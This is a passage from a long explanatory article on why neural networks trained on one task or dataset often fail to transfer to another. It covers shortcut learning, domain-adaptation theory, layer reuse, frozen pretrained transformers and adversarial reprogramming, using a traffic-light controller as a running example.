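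where the two terms are the errors in the path and the map, and $\lambda$ sets how much the map counts. On the third dataset, answers to questions take the place of paths. An overhead map has the same form whichever cameras took the pictures, so the task pushes the model towards features that describe positions on the road. Azevedo and colleagues deliberately kept the map-drawing module weak. A stronger module could work out the positions by itself, and when they tried one, the planned paths got worse. Engineers can remove the module after training, so it does not slow the car's decisions.

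When the model was trained only on Waymo's data, the map task cut its error on the unseen rig by 10.1 per cent. The gain shrank as Azevedo and colleagues added the other datasets. With all three in use, the map task made the model slightly worse on a second unseen dataset. Training on more rigs improved transfer considerably, even without the map task. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that the model learns partly the same thing from varied data as from the map task, and they warn that a technique tested on one dataset may help much less when several are available.

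Neither giving the model each camera's position and lens settings as extra inputs nor distorting the training pictures improved transfer on its own. Both helped a little in combination with the map task. The model trained on only three camera rigs, which may provide too few settings for it to learn how distances depend on them.

### Easier versions of Atari games

Studies of game-playing networks have found this kind of fragility for years, including Marcus's example of the moved paddle in Breakout. In 2018, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling showed that networks trained on Atari games did badly on harder variants of the same games. Such results are hard to interpret because people also score lower when a game gets harder.

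Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made Atari games easier. They built more than 200 variations by changing values in a game's memory while it ran. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a motorway, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In Space Invaders, they shifted the player's shields by as little as one pixel, a change that people often don't notice.

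Their clearest example is Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The opposing paddle, which the game controls, follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good clue to the ball's height, and trained networks come to rely on it. When Blüml and colleagues made the opposing paddle stand still while the ball flew away from it, the game became no harder, yet the networks' scores dropped. Inspecting a network beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because standard tools for showing which parts of the screen influence its choices highlight the ball as well as both paddles. The network therefore appears to be using the right information.

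The human comparison covered 15 games, with one variation of each and about 130 volunteers. Each volunteer practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. Average scores were clearly higher on the variation than on the original in 13 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that chase the player, and more noticeably lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. Among the networks that play directly from the screen, the one trained with the IMPALA method held up best, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

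The gap is large, but the comparison is looser than the paper's title implies. The volunteers always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They also already knew about cars and balls, whereas each network had been trained only on one version of one game, for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's speed. A network can also lose a large percentage of its score and still score high. Averaged over a wider set of variations, the IMPALA network stayed above the level of expert human players.

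Most of the networks in the study use training methods published between 2015 and 2018, and none is a general-purpose model. They are reasonably similar to a traffic-light controller, which is also a small network trained on one task, but the results do not apply to much larger and more broadly trained systems.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that work from a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and sizes, instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents. The best of them, which choose actions using decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests), lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. Changes to how a game plays still hurt most of the object-based agents badly. In Pong, such agents can learn the same shortcut because the list also includes the opponent's paddle.

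### What the successes have in common

Varied training helps in both traffic and driving. In the *Unicorn* experiments, GESA had shorter average queues on all four road networks of a standard test set after training on six networks together than after training on each separately. On the Ingolstadt network, the average queue fell from 1.15 vehicles to 0.09. Zhu and Tan varied both the traffic and the share of connected cars during training in Qinzhou. But variety helps only if it covers the kind of change that comes later. Unicorn had trained on three road networks before it failed in Jinan, but all three were regular and artificial.

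The successful systems also have inputs and outputs that mean the same thing everywhere. A planned path in metres works for any car, and the coefficient α works for any junction. This is necessary for transfer without retraining, but it is not enough. In the altered Pong, the screen and the joystick work as before, and the networks still lose points.

Rules written by people help most dependably, but relying on them limits what learning can add. In Qinzhou, the learned choice of α reduced delay by 7 per cent compared with the best fixed value that Zhu and Tan tried. On the artificial grid, CROSS, which picks the phases itself, had 73 per cent less delay than max-pressure, but in Jinan and Hangzhou it had at least twice max-pressure's delay. Letting a network decide more can improve its results further where it has trained, but also make them worse elsewhere. Max-pressure works in a new city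 because its designers knew what all junctions have in common, so they deserve part of the credit for the move to Lianyungang. That part of the controller would not help it drive a car.

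## Why does training on one task not give ability at another?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on the training data. Two sets of weights that give the same outputs on that data have the same loss, so training does not favour the one that would also work elsewhere. This is why specialised controllers can fail even at their own task in an unfamiliar city, and why they do not learn a second task while training for the first.

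### Several rules with the same score

In a small demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features give the right answer for every training picture: the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and the position. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures showed that this was the intended rule.

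Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It works on data that resemble the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. They describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia cases than others. Suppose 80 of 100 scans from one hospital show pneumonia, and 10 of 100 from another. A network that always answers "yes" for the first hospital and "no" for the second is right on 170 of 200 scans, without using any information about the lungs. The networks that followed the opponent's paddle in Pong had also learned a shortcut.

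Sometimes the training data favour the shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. The marks may reflect things the doctors knew that the picture does not show, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. In the stars and moons example, by contrast, a network that went by shape would have scored just as well as one that went by position. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

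To find out how much such networks differ, they trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on the same photographs, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, heavily distorted photographs, and photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

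| Test pictures | 50 copies of the standard network | 30 copies of the larger, pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of the standard network differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones, so engineers could not have used the usual test to pick out the copies that handled distortion better. D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in ten networks that detect eye disease. Two of them had nearly identical patterns of confidence on images from four familiar types of camera, but clearly different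 ones on images from a fifth type that was missing from the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that good performance on data unlike the training data may be an accident, so doing well in one unfamiliar city is not enough reason to trust a controller.

But chance accounts for only a small part of the failure. All the copies of the standard network did badly on pixelated pictures, losing about 56 percentage points on average, while changing the seed typically moved the result by two or three points. Something other than chance must lead training to rules that fail on such pictures.

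### Why the easy rule comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that ordinary training favours the easy rule in one simple problem. Each input is a long list of numbers, all either 1 or −1. The right answer is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. In most training examples, the third number happens to equal the right answer. The remaining numbers are noise.

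The third number predicts the answer on its own, so most examples push its weights in a consistent direction, and those weights grow exponentially. Neither of the first two numbers predicts anything by itself, so the early pushes on their weights largely cancel out. Once the network gets most examples right by a wide margin, those examples hardly change the weights, and learning slows down while the true rule is still suppressed. By the end, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples that fit the shortcut and 0 per cent on the exceptions. This happens with roughly as much data as the network would have needed to learn the true rule if the third number had been noise too.

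The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes that the share of exceptions in the data shrinks toward zero as the lists get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule too, though it does not forget the shortcut.

Experiments in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) suggest that a strong shortcut can even help a network learn a rule that works without it. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had to determine whether the sum of a list of whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check if the largest number was odd. None of the two-layer networks learned a rule that worked without the shortcut when it gave the right answer in half of the training examples, but 77 per cent did when it was right in 90 per cent. The paper's hypothesis is that these networks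 master the shortcut first, after which the examples that fit it have almost no effect and further learning comes mainly from the exceptions. Single-layer networks were more likely to get stuck on the shortcut at 90 per cent than at 50.

A network can therefore learn a shortcut first and the true rule later, provided that it is large enough and meets enough exceptions, which raise its loss when it relies on the shortcut. Size alone is not enough, since *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that shortcut-like associations in the training text cause confident errors in language models, and that these errors persist as the models grow.

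### A limit on the error in a second city

Domain adaptation is the branch of transfer research that deals with a fixed interface and a change in the situations or the right answers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on how often a trained function $h$, which answers yes or no, will be wrong on the target task:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

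The first term on the right, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the share of source inputs on which $h$ is wrong. The second, half the divergence $d$, measures how differently the source and target inputs are distributed. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions the network could have learned, between how often the two functions disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one of these functions achieves. In practice, estimating the divergence from limited data adds another term, which shrinks as the amount of data grows.

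To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the function with the lowest combined error. On the target task, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target inputs is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than on source inputs. On source inputs they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most its source error plus $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ plus $\lambda$, the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on the two tasks.

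Suppose a network predicts whether the queue at a red light will clear during the next green, and is wrong 5 per cent of the time in the city where it was trained. For any two functions in its class, the rate at which they disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between that city and a second one. The best single function for both cities is wrong 1 per cent of the time in the first and 3 per cent in the second, a total of 4 per cent. The network will therefore be wrong at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19 per cent of the time in the second city, and perhaps much less often.

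Suppose two tasks have the same inputs but opposite answers. In one, the answer is yes if the northern queue is longer than the eastern one, and in the other, the answer is yes if it is not. The divergence is zero because the inputs are the same. But a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs in one task is wrong on nine tenths in the other, and the combined error of every function is exactly 1. The limit is therefore at least 1, which rules out no error rate because no function can be wrong more than 100 per cent of the time.

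A network that had learned the first of these tasks perfectly would get every answer wrong on the second, but swapping its "yes" and "no" would correct them all, much like relabelling the actions of the car that someone turned round. The formula applies only to functions that engineers use unchanged, so a large $\lambda$ is no evidence that a network would be hard to adapt.

A large total does not prove failure either. Suppose the source inputs are pictures of a junction by day and the target inputs are pictures of it at night. The network could have learned to output "no" for every picture, or to output "yes" whenever the picture is dark. Those two functions always agree by day and always disagree at night, so half the divergence is 1 and the limit is useless. Yet a network that compares the queues correctly in both kinds of light may make no mistakes at night.

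Engineers can estimate the divergence without labelled data from the target task. They train a classifier to guess which city an input came from, and the worse it guesses, the smaller the divergence. They need labelled data from both cities to estimate $\lambda$. When the second task is a different job, $\lambda$ matters most, and they cannot measure it until they have labelled data for that job.

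### Tasks with different inputs

The formula does not apply to the move from traffic control to driving, because it requires both tasks to give yes-or-no answers to inputs from the same set. Here the traffic control network takes queue counts as input, and the driving network takes camera pictures.

Other theories allow different inputs if someone can translate both tasks into shared terms. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study carried out between 2018 and 2021, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo note that behaviour learned in one task's states cannot readily be used in another's. They address this with state abstraction, which maps different concrete states to the same abstract one. For example, a skill for unlocking doors should depend on the abstract ideas of a key and a door, whatever the door's colour or the key's shape. A policy written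 in these terms can carry over where the two tasks' abstract states overlap, and Vereecken and colleagues found that such skills sped up learning considerably in new tasks. The abstract states of a signal controller and a driver overlap very little, apart from who goes first at a crossing.

### What no learning method can do

Even with a shared interface, no method can guarantee success from source data alone. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered methods that receive source examples with the right answers and target inputs without them. They examined three assumptions:

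- the divergence between the two sets of inputs is small;
- a single function does well on both tasks, so $\lambda$ is small;
- any given input has the same right answer in both tasks, which researchers call covariate shift.

The first two assumptions together are enough for success. The third does not guarantee success when combined with only one of the others, even though it sounds at least as strong as they do. For any method and any number of examples, there is a target task that meets both assumptions but on which the method has at least a 50 per cent chance of getting at least half of the inputs wrong.

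In a version of their construction that uses queues, every queue in the source city has an odd length in metres, and the right answer is always no. Every queue in the target city has an even length, and the right answer there is either always yes or always no. The method receives the same data in both cases. If the function it produces is wrong on 30 per cent of target queues in one case, it is wrong on 70 per cent in the other, so it must do badly in at least one. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no length occurs in both cities. The divergence is also tiny if the available functions can only compare a length with a threshold, because odd and even lengths alternate so closely.

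No real city is like this. The theorem implies that nobody can guarantee successful transfer without either an assumption about how the tasks are related or correct answers from the target task. It does not imply that transfer usually fails.

Engineers often try to improve transfer by giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs, but whether this helps depends on assumptions about the right answers in the target task. Suppose that the right answer in the source city is yes for queues up to 70 metres, no from 70 to 90, and yes again from 90 to 100, with all lengths equally common. The available functions can only answer yes below some threshold and no above it. The best threshold is 70 metres, which is wrong only for queues over 90. If all queues in the target city are between 90 and 100 metres and the right answer is still yes, this function is wrong every time, and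 giving enough weight to the long source queues corrects every error. If the right answer for those queues in the target city is no, the original function is always right and the same reweighting makes it wrong every time, even though the source data and target inputs have not changed.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the problem may remain hard even under very strong assumptions, and that the amount of data needed may then grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of that data can be target inputs without answers, which are often cheap to collect.

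The impossibility theorems no longer apply once engineers have some right answers from the target task. They can then train on a mixture that gives weight $w$ to target errors and $1-w$ to source errors. According to the 2009 paper, the mixed error differs from the true target error by at most

$$(1-w)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda\right)$$

For the two cities above, equal weights give 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.04) = 0.07. Raising $w$ to 1 removes the difference, but then the network learns only from the target sample, which may be small.

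### No free lunch

Arguments against general AI sometimes cite a broader result, the "no free lunch" theorems that the mathematician David Wolpert published in 1996. According to these theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average over every conceivable problem. If a task has three possible situations, each with a yes-or-no answer, and training reveals two of the answers, the third can still be yes or no. If both count equally, every method gets the third answer right half the time, whether it uses the data or guesses at random. The same reasoning applies to transfer, where the gains and losses from earlier training cancel out exactly when averaged over all conceivable target tasks.

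But this average treats every assignment of answers to situations as equally likely. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give about a million situations, and the number of ways to answer all of them is 2 multiplied by itself about a million times. In almost all of these, similar situations have unrelated answers, so knowing the right phase for a queue of 11 cars would not help predict the right phase for 12. If the theorem ruled out transfer between real tasks, it would also rule out learning a single real task from examples, which networks can do. Real tasks have a lot in common. For example, cars keep moving when they are out of sight, and nearby objects look larger than distant ones in both parking and overtaking. The theorem shows that learning always depends on some regularity of this kind, but not how much regularity two particular tasks share.

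### Training on many tasks

Training on varied tasks can narrow down which rule a network learns when one task cannot determine it. Jonathan Baxter developed the basic theory in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). He assumed that tasks come from a common environment and that the learner looks for a set of functions containing a good solution to each training task. He proved, under certain restrictions, that a set that works for enough training tasks will probably also work for new tasks from the same environment. Ben-David and colleagues note in their 2009 paper that bounds of this type can be useful even when the best function differs greatly from task to task, though they need labelled data from every task.

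Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020), made the saving more explicit. In their model, every task uses the same representation, which turns raw inputs into useful features, followed by a small function of its own. If $C_{\text{shared}}$ and $C_{\text{own}}$ measure the complexity of the two parts, the data needed to learn the representation from $t$ tasks grow in proportion to

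$$C_{\text{shared}} + t\,C_{\text{own}}$$

and a new task then needs data only in proportion to $C_{\text{own}}$. With a shared complexity of 10,000 and 100 for each task's own part, one task learned alone costs 10,100 units of data. Fifty tasks learned together cost 15,000, or 300 each, and the fifty-first costs 100.

This works only if the training tasks are diverse, meaning that together they use every feature the new task needs. Suppose a hundred signal-control tasks all depend on how many vehicles are waiting and how fast they are moving, but none depends on which way a vehicle's front wheels are turned. The shared layers can then discard the wheel angle without increasing the loss. A driver needs that information to anticipate a car pulling out, and training on a hundred more signal tasks of the same kind would not restore it. Training tasks that varied in the wrong way may also explain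 Unicorn's failure in Jinan.

In *Task Generalization with AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), Abedsoltan and colleagues study tasks made up of $T$ steps, each of which is one of $d$ operations. There are $d^T$ such tasks, so ten operations and five steps give 100,000. They prove that training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to $d$ can in principle be enough for all of them, and they found this kind of generalisation in transformers that wrote out their intermediate steps. The new tasks can far outnumber the training tasks, but they all combine operations the network has already practised. Controlling traffic lights from queue counts does not involve working out distances from camera pictures, so a network would not learn to do that from any number of traffic-light tasks.

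## What in a trained network can be reused?

The theory of shared representations assumes that different tasks need some of the same features. Only experiments can show whether a network trained on one task contains features that another task can use. The usual method is to copy some of its layers into a new network and see how well the new network learns the other task.

### Early layers and late layers

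The first layer of almost every network trained on photographs learns to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) write in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that this is so common that researchers who see anything else suspect a bug. The last layer is tied to its task, because each of its units stands for one of that task's answers, such as "lynx". Yosinski and colleagues called features general if they also suit another task, and specific if they do not. They then measured where in the network features stop being general.

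They used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They divided the categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. To test the first three layers, they copied them from the A network into a new network, froze them, gave the other five random starting weights and trained those five on B. They did this for every number of copied layers from one to seven. As a control, they also copied layers from the B network into new networks for B, so that the copied features had been learned on the same task.

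Copying one or two layers from the A network barely reduced accuracy. Copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four or more reduced it further. But the control networks also lost accuracy when they kept three to six layers, and lost most with four or five. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and training new upper layers did not produce an equally good combination while the lower ones stayed fixed. This effect caused most of the loss at three to five layers, while features specific to A caused most of it at six and seven.

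In a second experiment, one half contained man-made things, such as pizzas and traffic lights, and the other contained natural things, such as strawberries and volcanoes. With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 points with the random halves.

These losses apply to frozen layers. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep training in the experiment with random halves, the new networks became about 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained on B alone. The gain remained after 450,000 further training steps. Control networks that trained just as long hardly improved, so the extra training time did not cause the gain.

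They also tried frozen layers of random weights in place of the copied ones. Any claim about reuse needs this control, because the trainable layers above a frozen layer can often use its output even if it only scrambles the input. Only accuracy beyond what frozen random layers achieve can be attributed to the source task. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more, so even features from the dissimilar half were much better than random ones. Yosinski and colleagues warn that other settings might have helped the random layers considerably. Earlier researchers had found random layers almost as good as trained ones in smaller networks.

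### Starting weights of the right size

Yosinski and colleagues' tasks all used ordinary photographs. Medical researchers often start from ImageNet weights too, although medical scans look nothing like those photographs. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested whether this helps a network diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina. They scored each network by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen diseased eye as more likely to be diseased than a randomly chosen healthy one. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the score of a standard network with 23.6 million parameters from 96.4 to 96.7 per cent. A network with 1.1 million parameters scored 95.8 per cent with or without them.

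Transfer helped more with only 5,000 retinal images, raising the large network's score from 92.2 to 94.6 per cent. But a network about a third of the size reached 93.6 per cent when trained from scratch. Part of what looks like transferred knowledge therefore just compensates for using a network too large for the data. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) also describes the benefit of ImageNet weights in medicine as inconsistent, particularly for grey-scale images.

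Raghu and colleagues found signs of real feature reuse only in the lowest couple of layers. But the lowest layers of the large networks changed little during training on the medical task even when they had started from random weights, so if a copied layer survives fine-tuning, that doesn't prove the new task needed it. In one of the smaller networks, training erased some of the copied edge detectors.

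They also found that copying only the scaling of the pretrained weights, and setting the weights randomly otherwise, could make training much faster, even though no features were reused. Scale matters because its effect compounds across layers. After ten layers, a signal shrinks to about a thousandth of its typical size if each layer halves it, and grows 58-fold if each layer makes it one and a half times as large. Both make training harder, and a network that has already learned something tends to have weights of a workable size.

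Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, separated the two benefits by cutting each target picture into square blocks and shuffling them. Large blocks still contain recognisable parts of objects, but shuffling single pixels destroys every edge and shape and keeps only the overall mix of pixel values. If pretraining helps only by supplying features, its benefit should vanish as the blocks shrink.

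The benefit of pretraining to final accuracy shrank with the block size on photographs and clip art, but not on quick line drawings. As the blocks got smaller, networks trained from scratch learned far more slowly, while pretrained ones kept roughly the same speed, even when the blocks were too small for their edge detectors to be useful. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that feature reuse matters a great deal when the pictures in the two tasks are similar, and that the gain in speed doesn't depend on it. Faster learning by a pretrained network is therefore not enough to show that it reused any knowledge.

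### A language model that sorts pictures

The boldest claim of reuse between unrelated tasks concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, which processes its input as a sequence of tokens. A token can be a piece of a word, or an image patch converted into a list of numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately.

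In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze a transformer's attention and feedforward layers. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer, and the parameters that mark each token's position or rescale signals inside the network. For a typical image task, the trained parameters made up 0.086 per cent of the total. The new input layer processes one image patch at a time, so only the frozen attention layers can combine information from different patches.

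The tasks included recalling a string of ones and zeros, applying a simple logical operation (XOR) to two such strings, working out nested expressions such as "the largest of 4, 3 and the smaller of 2 and 3", recognising handwritten digits, sorting small photographs into ten categories, and sorting proteins into 1,195 types of fold. In a harder version of the photograph task, the model received a grey picture one pixel at a time. Lu and colleagues reported that the frozen model did about as well as transformers trained entirely on each task.

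They also ran two controls with frozen random weights. One used GPT-2's ordinary random starting weights. The other used random weights whose average and spread matched the trained model's in each layer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Weights trained on text | Random, with matched average and spread | Ordinary random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling strings | 100 | 100 | 75.8 |
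| XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nested expressions | 38.4 | 37.4 | 34.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| Photographs | 68.2 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | 38.6 | 33.1 | 36.1 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 11.0 | 9.3 |

A transformer with random weights solves XOR perfectly, so GPT-2's success on that task is no evidence that anything transferred from text. Random weights scaled to match the magnitude of GPT-2's account for most of the trained model's advantage on nested expressions and digits, and for about half on proteins. On photographs, the scaled random weights did worse than ordinary random weights, so the text-trained weights must have supplied something other than magnitude. That contribution need not have been specific to language. Lu and colleagues pretrained another transformer solely on recalling strings of ones and zeros, and with its layers frozen it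 recognised 97.8 per cent of the digits.

### The reply on learning rates

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, showed that the comparison with full training was unfair. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues used the same rate for all but one of their tasks. That rate suited the frozen model, but when all the weights were trained, it was just below the point where performance collapses. Rothermel and colleagues reran four of the tasks at many rates and chose the best for each condition using data kept separate from the final test. They also fixed a bug in the nested-expression task that had cut off long expressions and dropped their closing brackets, making many impossible to solve.

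| What is trained | Nested expressions | Digits | Photographs | Photographs, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small parts only, rest frozen and random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Small parts only, rest frozen after text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Everything, from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Everything, from text-trained weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Training the whole network now beats freezing layers on all four tasks, and by more than ten points on nested expressions and ordinary photographs. This contradicts the idea that a language model already contains all the computation these tasks need. Frozen layers trained on text still beat frozen random layers on every task. When everything is trainable, starting from text-trained weights clearly helps with the pixel-by-pixel photographs, helps very slightly with digits, and makes little difference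 on the other two tasks.

In the reply, the frozen random transformer recognised 98.0 per cent of the digits once its learning rate was tuned, compared with 91.7 per cent in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The gap between it and the text-trained model shrank from 6.3 percentage points to half a point. A poorly tuned control can therefore create most of an apparent transfer effect.

### Practice on meaningless data

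Researchers have found similar effects in control tasks, which are closer to driving. Reid, Yamada and Gu reported in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) that a transformer learned simulated robot movement and Atari games better, and three to six times faster, if it was first trained on text. It learned these tasks from recordings of other agents' behaviour.

A year later, in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues replaced the text with artificial sequences. Sequences of independent random symbols helped as much as a large collection of text, and sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before it helped even more. Independent random symbols contain no information about robots or anything else, so the benefit of pre-training on Wikipedia did not come from knowledge of the world.

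Later experiments use artificial data to prepare models for language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes according to a rule that depends on its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a small network computes the rule. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on 164 million tokens of patterns generated by these automata before training them on text. This improved later language modelling by up to 6 per cent and made training up to 1.6 times faster. It also worked better than preliminary training on about ten times as much good-quality text, which is hard to explain if preliminary training helps by supplying facts or vocabulary.

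Better scaling of the weights could explain some of these results, but probably not all of them. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which uses data from simple algorithms and cellular automata, reports that different types of artificial data improve different algorithmic skills. The benefits extend to computer code and informal mathematics and persist after fine-tuning. Transferring only certain layers sometimes works better than transferring the whole network. If better scaling were the only benefit, the type of data should matter much less. A more likely explanation is that the networks learn general operations on sequences, such as finding the earlier item that matches the current one, which is useful in code, in prose and in a recording of a robot's movements.

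Both content and generic computation can transfer, and the balance depends on how closely the two tasks' data are related. A network moved from one set of photographs to another reuses features of photographs. When a network moves between text and robot control, the evidence suggests that the benefit comes mainly from generic operations and better-scaled weights. Many methods for moving a model to a new kind of data assume that it can serve as a universal encoder. *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (2024) tests this assumption. Rothermel and colleagues' results give the assumption little support, since the frozen model performed much worse than a fully trained one.

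### Making a frozen classifier count squares

All these methods change at least some of the weights. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six networks trained on ImageNet and gave them new tasks by altering the input, without changing any weights.

In the simplest task, the network had to count between one and ten white squares in a picture 36 pixels wide. Elsayed and colleagues placed this picture in the middle of a coloured frame 299 pixels wide, the image size they fed to the networks. They assigned the first ten ImageNet categories to the ten possible counts, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. They then trained the frame using a program that, for each example, worked backward through the frozen network to find how each pixel of the frame should change to make the right category more likely. They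 used the same finished frame for every picture.

The six networks counted correctly in 97.6 to 99.99 per cent of cases. With other frames, they recognised 95 to 97.5 per cent of handwritten digits and put 59 to 69 per cent of small photographs in the correct category out of ten. They did about as well on digits whose pixels Elsayed and colleagues had scrambled, so resemblance between digits and ImageNet photographs does not explain the digit results.

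A fixed frame can change what a network does because the units are not linear. Suppose a unit turns negative sums into zero and receives a total of 5 from the small picture. If the frame adds 2, the unit outputs 7. If the frame adds −20, the unit outputs 0, as it would for any other small picture that contributes less than 20. The frame can switch some units off and leave others working, which selects one of many computations the network could perform. If every unit passed on its weighted sum unchanged, the frame would add a fixed amount to each output, whatever the picture showed. This could favour one answer over another, but it could not alter how the network processes the picture.

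This weakens the third step in the argument from the traffic-light case, that a different task needs a different function. The classifier computes the same function with or without the frame. Training fitted that function to photographs. Nobody chose how it would respond to digits inside a strange border, but those responses happen to be usable for a second task.

The information about the second task came from new labelled examples and is stored in the frame, which contains about 264,000 adjustable numbers for the counting task. The frame is identical for a picture of three squares and a picture of seven, so the processing that distinguishes them must happen in the frozen network. A translator in front of the traffic controller, by contrast, would do the whole job itself. A training program outside the network, which was given the correct answers, found this new use for it.

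### Does the classifier's training matter?

Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit task on six untrained networks with random weights. One reached 93 per cent accuracy, but the others reached only 10 to 45 per cent. This suggested that training on ImageNet had made the trained networks reprogrammable, although Elsayed and colleagues noted that badly scaled random weights might also explain the low scores.

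Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found that the scale of the signals was a large part of the problem. The networks contain normalisation layers, which are meant to keep signals at a standard size using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network these layers hold default values and do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each network to give the layers sensible values. They also combined the inputs differently, stretching the digit to full size and blending it faintly into the trained pattern. With the digit contributing about 4.6 per cent of the blend, five random networks recognised 89 to 92 per cent of digits and the sixth recognised 72 per cent.

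This is a strong result for untrained networks, but recognising digits is an easy test. Lu and colleagues put the accuracy of a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixels, at 92 per cent. None of the random networks clearly beat that, whereas all the trained networks in the original experiment did. The original training may therefore contribute something, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much.

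Englert and Lazić also proved two results about small networks with one hidden layer. If the weights are random and the layer has no more units than the network has inputs, a suitable pattern can make the network almost perfectly accurate on certain simple tasks. But very long training on certain types of data can leave a network unable to do better than guessing on some other tasks, whatever pattern is used. In theory, then, specialised training can remove flexibility that a random network had. They left testing whether this happens in practice to later experiments.

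### Back to the traffic lights

Applying these findings to the traffic-light controller is an inference, because the experiments used images, text, proteins and simulated robots. In image networks, the general features are in the layers nearest the input, but the controller's first layer is one of the two that engineers would have to replace. The middle layer would lose its neighbours on both sides, and Yosinski and colleagues found that cutting a network on just one side was enough to do damage.

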